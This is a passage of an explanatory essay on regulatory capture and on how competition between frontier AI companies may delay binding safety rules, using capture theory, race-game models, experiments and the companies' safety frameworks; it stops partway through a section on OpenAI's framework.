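# Regulatory capture and competition between AI companies: how racing slows binding safety rules

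## What regulatory capture means, and what it means for AI companies to race

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Scholars developed the idea from the 1950s onwards to explain why American agencies meant to regulate railways, airlines and broadcasters so often seemed to serve them. A few companies now build the most capable AI systems and compete hard to stay ahead of one another, while legislatures in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere decide what safety duties to place on them. This competition may be delaying or weakening those duties. Whether that would count as capture depends on how the term is defined.

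### Two conditions

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on the social science literature to define regulatory capture in AI. Under its definition, capture requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers.

Regulatory capture requires that a company influence regulation in a way that harms the public. If a company's engineers show a legislative committee that a safety test in a draft bill cannot detect the danger it is meant to catch, and the committee substitutes a better test, there is no capture because the public has gained. There is also no capture if a legislature passes a sound rule but an ordinary fight over spending leaves the regulator without enough money to enforce it. The public loses, but no company caused the loss.

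*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses a stricter definition. Under it, an industry captures regulation only if it intentionally steers the rules away from the public interest, and does so consistently or repeatedly. A firm that merely profits from a regulator's mistake doesn't meet this definition. The repetition requirement is hard to apply to AI law, which is so new that a single weakened bill may be most of the record in a given legislature.

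Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* expresses with simple arithmetic. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs and C the loss that capture causes. The regulation is worth having if B − K is at least some cutoff η. Capture is strong if it brings the total below the cutoff, so that B − K − C < η, and weak if it does not. With benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a cutoff of zero, a loss of 3 from capture leaves a rule that is still worth keeping, while a loss of 7 leaves one that does more harm than good. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. But this calculation assumes that a rule exists. If lobbyists kill a bill, the loss is the net benefit it would have brought, and anyone alleging capture has to estimate that for a law that never took effect.

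### Strict rules and weak rules

The older theory of capture is about strict rules. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can coerce, which firms cannot, and Stigler considered what an industry would most want from it. An industry would prefer a rule that keeps new firms out to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then take a share of it.

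Stigler's examples came mostly from transport. The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the American airline regulator, had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, even though they hauled far more freight. In classic capture, as in these cases, established firms obtain strict rules that keep new competitors out.

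Carpenter and Moss added the opposite case, corrosive capture, in which industry obtains weak rules, weak enforcement or no rules. They give as a plausible example two federal banking regulators that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. This is a use of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, and preemption has since become a main subject of dispute in AI regulation. Moss and Carpenter think industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to extend it. This may be partly because firms can coordinate more easily to lower compliance costs, which helps nearly all of them, than to create an entry barrier, which helps some and hurts others.

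Companies in the same industry can both oppose regulation and seek it. Tobacco companies fought the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it tried to regulate cigarettes in the 1990s, but in the following decade Philip Morris lobbied for FDA regulation. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, the political scientist Philip Wallach says this change is easy to read as an attempt to keep new competitors out. Wei and colleagues say that people who write about AI mostly use "capture" to mean only this classic kind, although the policy experts they interviewed worried more about weak rules or none.

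### Why a few companies can out-organise the public

Either kind of capture leaves most people worse off, even though most people can vote. According to ProMarket (2021), an online publication on competition and regulation, Stigler drew on the work of the economist Mancur Olson to explain why the majority still loses. Everyone in a group gains from a successful campaign whether or not they helped pay for it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. A small group of producers overcomes this problem more easily than a scattered public.

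In Stigler's example, oil import quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, or about $25 each for a population of roughly 200 million. That was too little to make it worth finding out that the quotas existed, let alone fighting them. The oil companies, however, gained enough from the quotas to justify a permanent lobbying operation. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries therefore makes determined enemies of them all and wins little gratitude from anyone else.

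Stigler tested part of this on occupational licensing, which raises the incomes of people who already hold a licence. Most of the occupations served a diffuse public, but veterinarians served a well-defined group, livestock farmers. Veterinarians obtained licensing later in states with more livestock relative to the rural population, as one would expect if the farmers resisted it. Stigler acknowledged that the wider statistical results were weak. More than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

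The argument applies fairly well to AI. In *Law Proofing the Future*, a case against hurried technology statutes, law professor Dickinson (2026) applies it to strict rules and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the laws meant to constrain them. It applies at least as well to weak rules. The cost of a safety duty falls on a few developers who can estimate it, while the benefit, a somewhat lower chance of harm at an unknown date, is spread over everybody. This is a good reason to expect lopsided lobbying, but it isn't evidence that the lobbying has worked in any particular case.

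### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

- a model of the public interest, specific enough that somebody could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Many accusations skip the last of these and argue from who gained. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, built a mathematical model to show how badly that can mislead. It describes a drug regulator that no company has captured and that wants to protect its reputation for keeping patients safe. Trial results arrive over time, and the regulator has to choose when to stop waiting and approve. The harm it has observed by time t is

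X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where μ is the drug's true danger, σ is the amount of noise in the trials and z(t) is a random term. Waiting gives the regulator a better estimate of μ, but it also angers patients who want the drug. So the regulator approves only once the payoff from approval exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

Large, established firms have an advantage in this scenario even though they have no political influence. The regulator has less to learn about a firm that has submitted many drugs, so it decides sooner, even if the firm's safety reputation is below average. The first firms to treat a disease get faster approval than later firms with better drugs. Big companies can also withstand delays better than start-ups that are running out of money. Someone who looked only at which firms benefited would wrongly conclude that they had captured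 the regulator.

Later writers made the same mistake about the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to widen the broadcast band, which they attributed to established stations protecting themselves from competition. Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found that listeners and radio manufacturers had supported the decision too. Wallach notes that some of the strongest support for a wider band came from broadcasters.

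The regulator of offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill is a harder case, because some of its officials took bribes and lavish gifts from the industry. But Carrigan, a scholar of regulation, found that voters and politicians had for years increasingly favoured production over caution. An agency's main failure can therefore come from a policy that voters wanted, even if some of its officials are corrupt.

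Wallach objects that the standard is so demanding that hardly anything meets it. Carpenter and Moss themselves name the Civil Aeronautics Board as the closest American case, but even there they call part of the proof elusive. They accept that they may miss real instances of capture, because they think false diagnoses are far more common. Wallach also complains that people who call an agency captured are accusing it of bad faith, which lets them avoid showing that its policy is bad.

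Some AI researchers use the term more loosely. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, and counted 249 instances in 100 news articles. They state that they did not aim to measure the extent of capture. Their figure counts reports of influence and the tactics behind it, and does not measure how many rules were made worse.

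The first of the three requirements may be the hardest to meet for AI. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one could infer the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works when an agency neglects its mandate, but it doesn't help when the dispute is over whether to pass a first statute, as in much of the fighting over AI safety. Carpenter and Moss also think that deregulation through elected legislators is less likely to count as capture than quiet erosion of regulation inside an agency, because voters can punish legislators. Anyone who accuses a legislature of capture for declining to act on AI therefore needs to argue explicitly that the missing rule would have done more good than harm.

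### Racing, and the companies that race

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can handle many kinds of task. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and DeepSeek is a Chinese one. Birhane and colleagues use "Big AI" for a wider group that also includes Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and the chip designer Nvidia. Laws have to define frontier developers with numerical thresholds, usually for the computing power used to train a model, the company's revenue, or both. Companies have a reason to lobby over these thresholds, and experts told Wei and colleagues that the industry had tried to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

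Racing is a form of competition in which a company develops AI as fast as possible because a rival would gain if it delayed. A company that would spend another six months on safety tests if its rivals stopped is racing. One that would still release on the same day, because it thinks the system is ready, is moving quickly but not racing. The alternative to racing is pacing, which means deliberately limiting the growth of AI capabilities to a rate that safety work can match.

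A binding rule is a legal duty backed by penalties or by the power to stop a release. A company can drop a voluntary commitment the day a competitor pulls ahead, but it has to keep following a binding rule, and it knows that its competitors in the same jurisdiction do too.

### Slow, delayed or captured

Suppose a bill that would require outside experts to test frontier models before release is still not law two years after its introduction.

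A safety rule may stall without anyone stopping it, because government procedures would be just as slow if the companies had no lobbyists. American bills have to pass two chambers, survive the filibuster (which lets a minority of senators block a vote) and escape a presidential veto. Carpenter and Moss cite these obstacles as an ordinary reason why rules stay as they are. Dickinson describes a similar problem in agencies, where procedural and analytical duties have piled up until regulators avoid making formal rules at all.

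Alternatively, a majority may have been ready to vote, and the companies persuaded its leaders to wait. That would be industry-delayed government, but the delay would not necessarily have harmed the public. If the bill relied on tests that nobody yet knew how to run, waiting may have produced a better law. Dickinson, who thinks early technology statutes tend to lock in mistakes and entrench incumbents, would expect delay to help more often than not.

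The word "capture" fits only if the companies caused the delay and the public is worse off for it. In practice, delay caused by companies is hard to separate from delay caused by slow institutions, because slow institutions make it easy for companies to cause delay. A bill has to pass every stage, so its opponents can stop it by winning at any one of them.

Racing could lead to capture by changing what AI companies want from government. In a race, any rule that slows them down threatens their position as well as their profits, so they lobby against such rules. Policymakers listen, partly because the companies know more about their systems than regulators can find out for themselves. Binding rules then arrive later or weaker than they otherwise would have, and the public bears more risk.

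Any step between racing and delayed safety rules can fail to happen. Rivals who fear one another may prefer a rule that slows them all. Companies that want different things may cancel out each other's lobbying, or legislators may ignore it. The rules might have come just as late without lobbying, and some of the bills that failed may have deserved to fail.

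## Why a racing company resists slowing alone but may accept a rule that binds everyone

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and it removes only part of the danger because they keep racing. If a rule slows every company at once, none has to fall behind. The same company can therefore have sound commercial reasons both to refuse to slow alone and to accept a binding rule. Whether it would accept one depends largely on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

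### A payoff table for two companies

Suppose two AI companies compete for a market worth 100, and each can either race or go slowly. If they go at the same speed, they split the market evenly. If only one races, it takes 80 and the other gets 20. Racing can also cause a disaster that destroys both businesses. The chance of this is 25% if one company races, 40% if both do, and zero if neither does. But if both go slowly, profits arrive later, which cuts the value of the market to 90.

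Each cell below gives A's expected payoff, then B's. For example, if both race, each has a 60% chance of keeping its half of the market, for an expected payoff of 30.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 45, 45 | 15, 60 |
| **A races** | 60, 15 | 30, 30 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, since it gets 60 instead of 45 if B goes slowly and 30 instead of 15 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 30 each, although each would get 45 if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Slowing alone would cut A's payoff to 15, but a binding rule that slowed both companies would raise each one's payoff to 45, so both should want the rule.

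These numbers are invented, and only their order matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence, makes the same point about its own table. The order depends on how dangerous racing is, so the next table changes only the chance of disaster.

| Chance of disaster if one races / both race | Both slow | Both race | Race against a slow rival | Slow against a racing rival | Result |
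|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 8% | 45 | 46 | 76 | 19 | Both race, and a rule would hurt both |
| 25% / 40% | 45 | 30 | 60 | 15 | Both race, and a rule would help both |
| 50% / 70% | 45 | 15 | 40 | 10 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 60% / 90% | 45 | 5 | 32 | 8 | Each slows whatever the other does |

With chances of 50% and 70%, a company no longer gains by racing against a slow rival, because racing yields 40 and going slowly yields 45. It still gains by racing against a rival that races, because racing yields 15 and going slowly yields 10. The companies might then both go slowly or both race, and in either case neither would gain by changing course alone. Each would go slowly if it trusted the other to do the same, and a credible rule could create that trust.

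*Against racing to AGI* rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of AI. It argues that racing isn't in the racer's own interest, because people overrate the gains and because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. On this view, the real situation is closer to the bottom two rows of the table.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that even a very large shared catastrophe need not deter everyone, contrary to what many people assume, because if the winner gains a big advantage, the fear of coming second removes the value of waiting. The table shows one way this could happen. In the bottom row, a company that slows alone cuts the chance of disaster from 90% to 60%. If one racer were as dangerous as two, slowing alone would not reduce the risk. A company with a racing rival would get half of the market if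 it raced and a fifth if it slowed, so it would race however high the risk was. A rule would still help both companies in that case, since it would stop the rival as well.

### How the danger changes what companies want

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the precipice*, in 2016. In the model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each company has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. The company with the highest c − s wins. A company with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.4, so it loses to a less capable company with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.5. A disaster leaves every company with nothing, but each still has a reason to cut safety in order to win, and each cut gives its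 rivals a reason to do the same.

Companies in that model choose only once, so they can't respond when a rival slows down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). Let A be a company's own capability and B its rival's. The company's profit at any moment is

exp(αA − βB),

where α is how much its own progress raises its profit and β, which is smaller than α, is how much its rival's progress lowers it. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no risk while the leading company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at some hazard rate and ends both companies' profits for good.

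The simplest case has a constant hazard λ above the threshold. Suppose the two companies start level with each other and with the threshold, and discount future profits at a rate r. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, since each gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. Relative to current profit, joint racing is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

If both pace, they move at the speed of the threshold. Their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but they run no risk, so joint pacing is worth

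1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), where λ is the danger the two companies avoid by pacing and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up.

With α − β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the cutoff hazard is 0.15. Pacing is worth 4 at any hazard. At a hazard of 0.10, racing is worth 5, so pacing would leave both companies worse off. At a hazard of 0.25, racing is worth only about 2.9, so both would be better off pacing.

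That doesn't mean they will pace. A company that slows while its rival keeps racing loses more than α − β, because its own growth falls and the rival's doesn't. Always racing therefore remains a good reply to a rival that always races until the hazard reaches a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, that cutoff is 0.30. Fudenberg and Koh prove that there are three regions, which in this example are:

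- **Hazard below 0.15:** joint racing is stable, and permanent joint pacing is not.
- **Hazard from 0.15 to 0.30:** racing and pacing are both stable.
- **Hazard above 0.30:** pacing is stable, and always racing is not.

"Stable" here means that neither company can gain by changing its strategy while the other company's stays the same. The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows when a rival's progress does more damage. If rivals didn't hurt each other, the region would disappear, and each company would slow down exactly when slowing was good for both.

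In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead can get stuck in the middle region because it expects its rival to race throughout. Relative to its initial profit, pacing until the rival catches up and then racing again is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448. Pacing would keep the leader safe for a while, but it would lose its lead for good, so it races. It would slow down if it expected the rival to pace after catching up.

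Companies can sometimes avoid racing without government intervention. Fudenberg and Koh show that companies in the middle region can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever after any breach, provided that each can see what the other is doing. Faster safety research also helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the two cutoffs fall from 0.15 and 0.30 to 0.06 and 0.12, because companies then give up much less growth by pacing.

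### From the model to a company's view of a rule

Fudenberg and Koh ask when companies would slow down without government intervention, so applying their model to a rule that forces both companies to slow down is an inference.

If the companies think the hazard is low, say 0.10, the rule cuts the value of each company from 5 to 4, so they should oppose it even if it binds everyone perfectly. If they think the hazard is moderate, say 0.25, the rule raises the value of each from 2.9 to 4. Neither can secure that gain by slowing alone, so they have reason to ask for the rule, or at least not to oppose it. Above 0.30 a rule matters less, since a company would no longer ignore the danger and race.

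Two companies in the same market can disagree about a bill simply because they disagree about the risk. Evidence that changes a company's estimate of that risk could change its lobbying, even if the market stays the same.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies consider only the danger to their own profits and ignore any harm to other people. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies took that harm into account. The public loses more from a disaster than the companies do, so it should want pacing at some levels of danger where the companies would still rather race. Corrosive capture is most likely at those levels.

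### What one company can achieve alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between slowing alone and slowing together. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A larger lead improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company ruins all three.

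When the companies in this model race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research. The takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. Gan chose the rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff, without counting harm to anyone else. The companies in the model would therefore want a far slower pace out of self-interest if each could be sure the others would slow down too.

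The reason they race anyway is that a month of delay has to pass a much harder test when one company decides alone. Let N be the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's lead on a company's odds and π the prize's share of the industry's value. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if, at the margin, slowing the whole industry by a month would cut the cumulative hazard by at least

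Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle for a company that waits alone is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, it is r, or 0.25%. Most of the difference arises because a company that waits alone loses some of its chance of winning the prize to the others. The rest arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

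If one company drops to the slow pace alone, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each could gain by speeding up again. The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four.

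Safety rules that don't limit speed have a smaller effect. Gan applied the model to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits. Even if audits raised the share of computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would race harder in response, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

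The size of these results depends on the inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as a scenario rather than as estimates. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 4%, which is still a large improvement but a much smaller one. If the chance is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce companies spending half their computing power on research. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should carry a higher risk. The claim that a common rule would serve the companies' own interests is therefore strongest if the danger is high, as in the payoff table.

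### Hidden progress and distrust

Companies often use their newest models internally for some time before releasing them, so a company can race in secret, which makes pacing harder to sustain. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, and a rival learns of the model only at deployment. By then the company that cheated has a lead the rival can't close.

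Under their formula, pacing in the earlier example survives a lag of up to about 3.8 periods at a hazard of 0.25, but only about 1.5 periods at 0.20 and no lag at all at 0.15. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models) track it.

The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did too. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines why that is hard to arrange. In its model of two companies, a company that stops can never restart, and the danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends once both have stopped. If each could instantly see the other stop, they would never push the technology beyond a definite limit. But if news of a stop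 arrives late, the rival keeps advancing after the first company stops, and the danger continues in the meantime. With long enough delays, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. In one of the paper's numerical examples, this happens when the news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive. There are also equilibria in which both companies stop, so slow news makes endless racing possible but not inevitable.

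Distrust does more damage. Suppose each company suspects that the other might be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. Using the paper's example with an average delay of two periods:

- If a company puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between about 9% and 17%, stopping together and racing forever are both possible.
- Above about 17%, stopping first can be worthwhile, and two rational companies become steadily less likely to race forever as trust rises.

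These thresholds are low because the example makes racing extremely dangerous, with a hazard ten times the discount rate. A milder danger would require more trust.

Better monitoring can make companies less likely to stop. If a company learns quickly what its rival is doing, it loses little by racing on until it has proof that the rival has stopped. When both companies reason this way, neither stops. In the same example, with trust at about 8%, stopping together becomes impossible once the average delay falls below about 2.3 periods. It becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods, because a company that stops first can then count on a quick response.

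These results suggest another reason a company might prefer a law to an agreement. Under an agreement, it has to judge whether its rival is sensible and honest. That judgement matters much less if a regulator can inspect the rival and stop it. But the law would need inspectors with quick access to unreleased models.

### How people behave in an experimental race

The evidence so far comes from mathematical models and experiments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how 338 online participants behaved in a simple race. Its design resembles that of *To regulate or not* (2019), an early race model in which safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly, while unsafe developers bear the risk of their own choices.

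Participants played in pairs as technology companies and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a company one step forward and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 2.4 per round instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player in front at the end won 100, and tied players split it. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

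These payoffs produce the same conflict as the table at the start of this section. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each expect a payoff of 59. With a maximum risk of 60%, two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 27. A player who always chose Safe against an Unsafe rival would get 5.4. A rule requiring both players to choose Safe would therefore help them at a maximum risk of 60%, and help them more at 90%. At 10% it would slightly hurt them, since two Unsafe players would each expect about 61.

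Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

The strongest other pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player who was level and had just played Safe would switch to Unsafe. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The difference was barely significant when the analysis took account of each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113).

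The finding about rivals' moves supports the idea that people match a competitor's risk-taking, as the race models lead us to expect. It can't show that competition caused the risk-taking, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group without one. Players who took risks endangered only their own winnings, whereas in the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, one company's disaster ruins its rivals too. The experiment therefore didn't test the situation in which companies have the most to gain from a common rule.

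Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for three Gemini models from Google. The rival's last move best predicted what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did, while the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano did.

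The models may not have understood the race. In a separate check, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the game correctly only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. The findings are of some interest to anyone who wants to simulate an AI race with language models, but they are very weak evidence about how companies would behave.

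### What the race models omit

Fudenberg and Koh model two companies, and Gan's main case has three. In both models, the companies agree about the danger and are alike except for any head start. Real companies differ in other ways and disagree about the danger, and a rule would affect them differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while a company that is behind races until it catches up. A law that held every company to the same speed from the day it passed would prevent the others from catching up and preserve the leader's advantage. A company in second or third place could therefore oppose such a law even if it thought the danger was serious. A law that applied only above a certain level of capability would be closer to the equilibrium, because it would let the others catch up.

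The companies in these models also care only about profit. Founders and employees may care about safety for its own sake, which would make a common rule easier to accept, or may want to be first for reasons that have little to do with money, which would make it harder.

Customers can make competition good for safety. Tsoy (2026) modelled a supply chain in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, in which one company provides a language model and several others build competing products on it. Competition generally led the companies selling the products to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The company providing the model could still invest too little, because it didn't receive the full value of the safety it created. Tsoy's examples of harm are toxic output, malicious use and misinformation. Customers can notice at least some of these and switch to a competitor.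 They have much less chance to respond this way to a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, so Tsoy's result probably does little to weaken the case for a rule against catastrophic risks.

The race models leave out politics, their most important omission for understanding regulatory capture. In these models, the common rule is already written and perfectly enforced. There is no legislature to persuade, and companies can't spend money to weaken the rule or shift its costs onto a rival. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the strategic interaction of firms, users and regulators as a question for future research.

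Politics could delay or prevent a rule even when every company would gain from it. Each company would still prefer the version that burdens its rivals most, and arguing over terms can delay a bill as much as opposing its purpose. A company that supports the general idea might also fight a particular bill because it expects a better one later. The models show that companies can have a motive to accept regulation, but they can't show that companies will act on it.

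### Why gaps in a rule bring the resistance back

A company gains from a common rule because its rivals have to slow down too. If some rivals don't slow down, complying with the rule starts to resemble slowing alone.

In the first payoff table, both companies race and get 30 if there is no rule. With a rule, a company that complies gets 45 if its rival also complies and 15 if the rival keeps racing. If q is the chance that the rival escapes the rule, complying is worth 45 − 30q on average, which is better than having no rule only if q is below 50%. When racing is more dangerous, with the chances of disaster at 50% and 70%, that limit rises to about 86%. The more danger a company sees, the higher the chance of escape it should tolerate. A company that sees little danger may oppose a rule even if its rival has only a fairly small chance of escaping it.

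A rival can escape a safety rule in several ways. It may be in another country, which is why some argue that regulation would give China the lead. It may fall below the rule's threshold for computing power or revenue. Or it may be an open-weight developer, which publishes its models for anyone to download and run. Customers could then switch to a free model whose development no rule had slowed, and regulators couldn't recall the copies already in circulation.

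Open publication can also slow a race. Gan shows that if every company published all its findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. But companies publish late and keep some research private, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign rivals. A single open-weight developer outside a rule is another competitor that the rule doesn't bind, because one company's openness doesn't create Gan's ideal conditions.

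A rule that covers every company can still fail if enforcement is weak. In the first payoff table, a company gains 15 by breaking the rule, whether or not its rival complies. If a regulator catches half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 30 to make compliance the better choice. With a fine of 20, both companies would keep racing and each would expect to pay 10 in fines. Each would end up with 20, compared with 30 if there were no rule, and the public would be no safer. With a fine of 40, both would comply and get 45, so they could rationally support the law.

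When a company says it can't support a bill because the bill leaves out its rivals, it may be describing its incentives accurately. But a company that wants no rule at all can make the same objection, because nearly every bill leaves out some rival. A company's motives are easier to judge by whether it supports amendments that would close the gap and strengthen enforcement.

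## What companies promise when rivals promise the same

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, in which each company lists the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it. Several frameworks now include clauses under which the company will accept more cost and delay if its competitors do too, which follows the logic of the race models. In 2026 the heads of several of these companies went further and publicly supported slowing down the whole industry.

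### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The original policy defined levels of capability and the precautions each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those precautions in place before reaching the next level. From October 2024, however, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

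In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise from its policy. In the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it explains the decision by describing a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this hasn't happened yet, so it dropped the pledge because it expected rivals to be careless. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

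The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. But it recommends that every developer be able to make a strong case that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to this higher standard alone.

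An appendix sets out when rivals' behaviour would lead Anthropic to do more. The first two rows below summarise Anthropic's promises to delay, and the third describes the case those promises don't cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
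| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it does |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No specific promise to delay |

The last row describes a close race against a reckless rival, where the race models predict the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and in April it amended the policy to make clear that it may pause whenever it sees fit. But a company is always free to pause, and a promise is useful because rivals and regulators can know in advance what the company will do.

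Both promises also apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, so a year at double speed would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

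That threshold may be close. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met it, because a July clarification excludes cases where AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays level. Anthropic also judges this itself, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

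The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments by rewriting the policy, and that some now regard all such promises as worthless. The episode at least shows how little a voluntary commitment binds a company. Anthropic dropped its central promise with the approval of its own board, and no outside body could stop it.

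### What other companies wrote

OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 allowing it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. It also promised to relax its requirements only if this didn't meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the rival.

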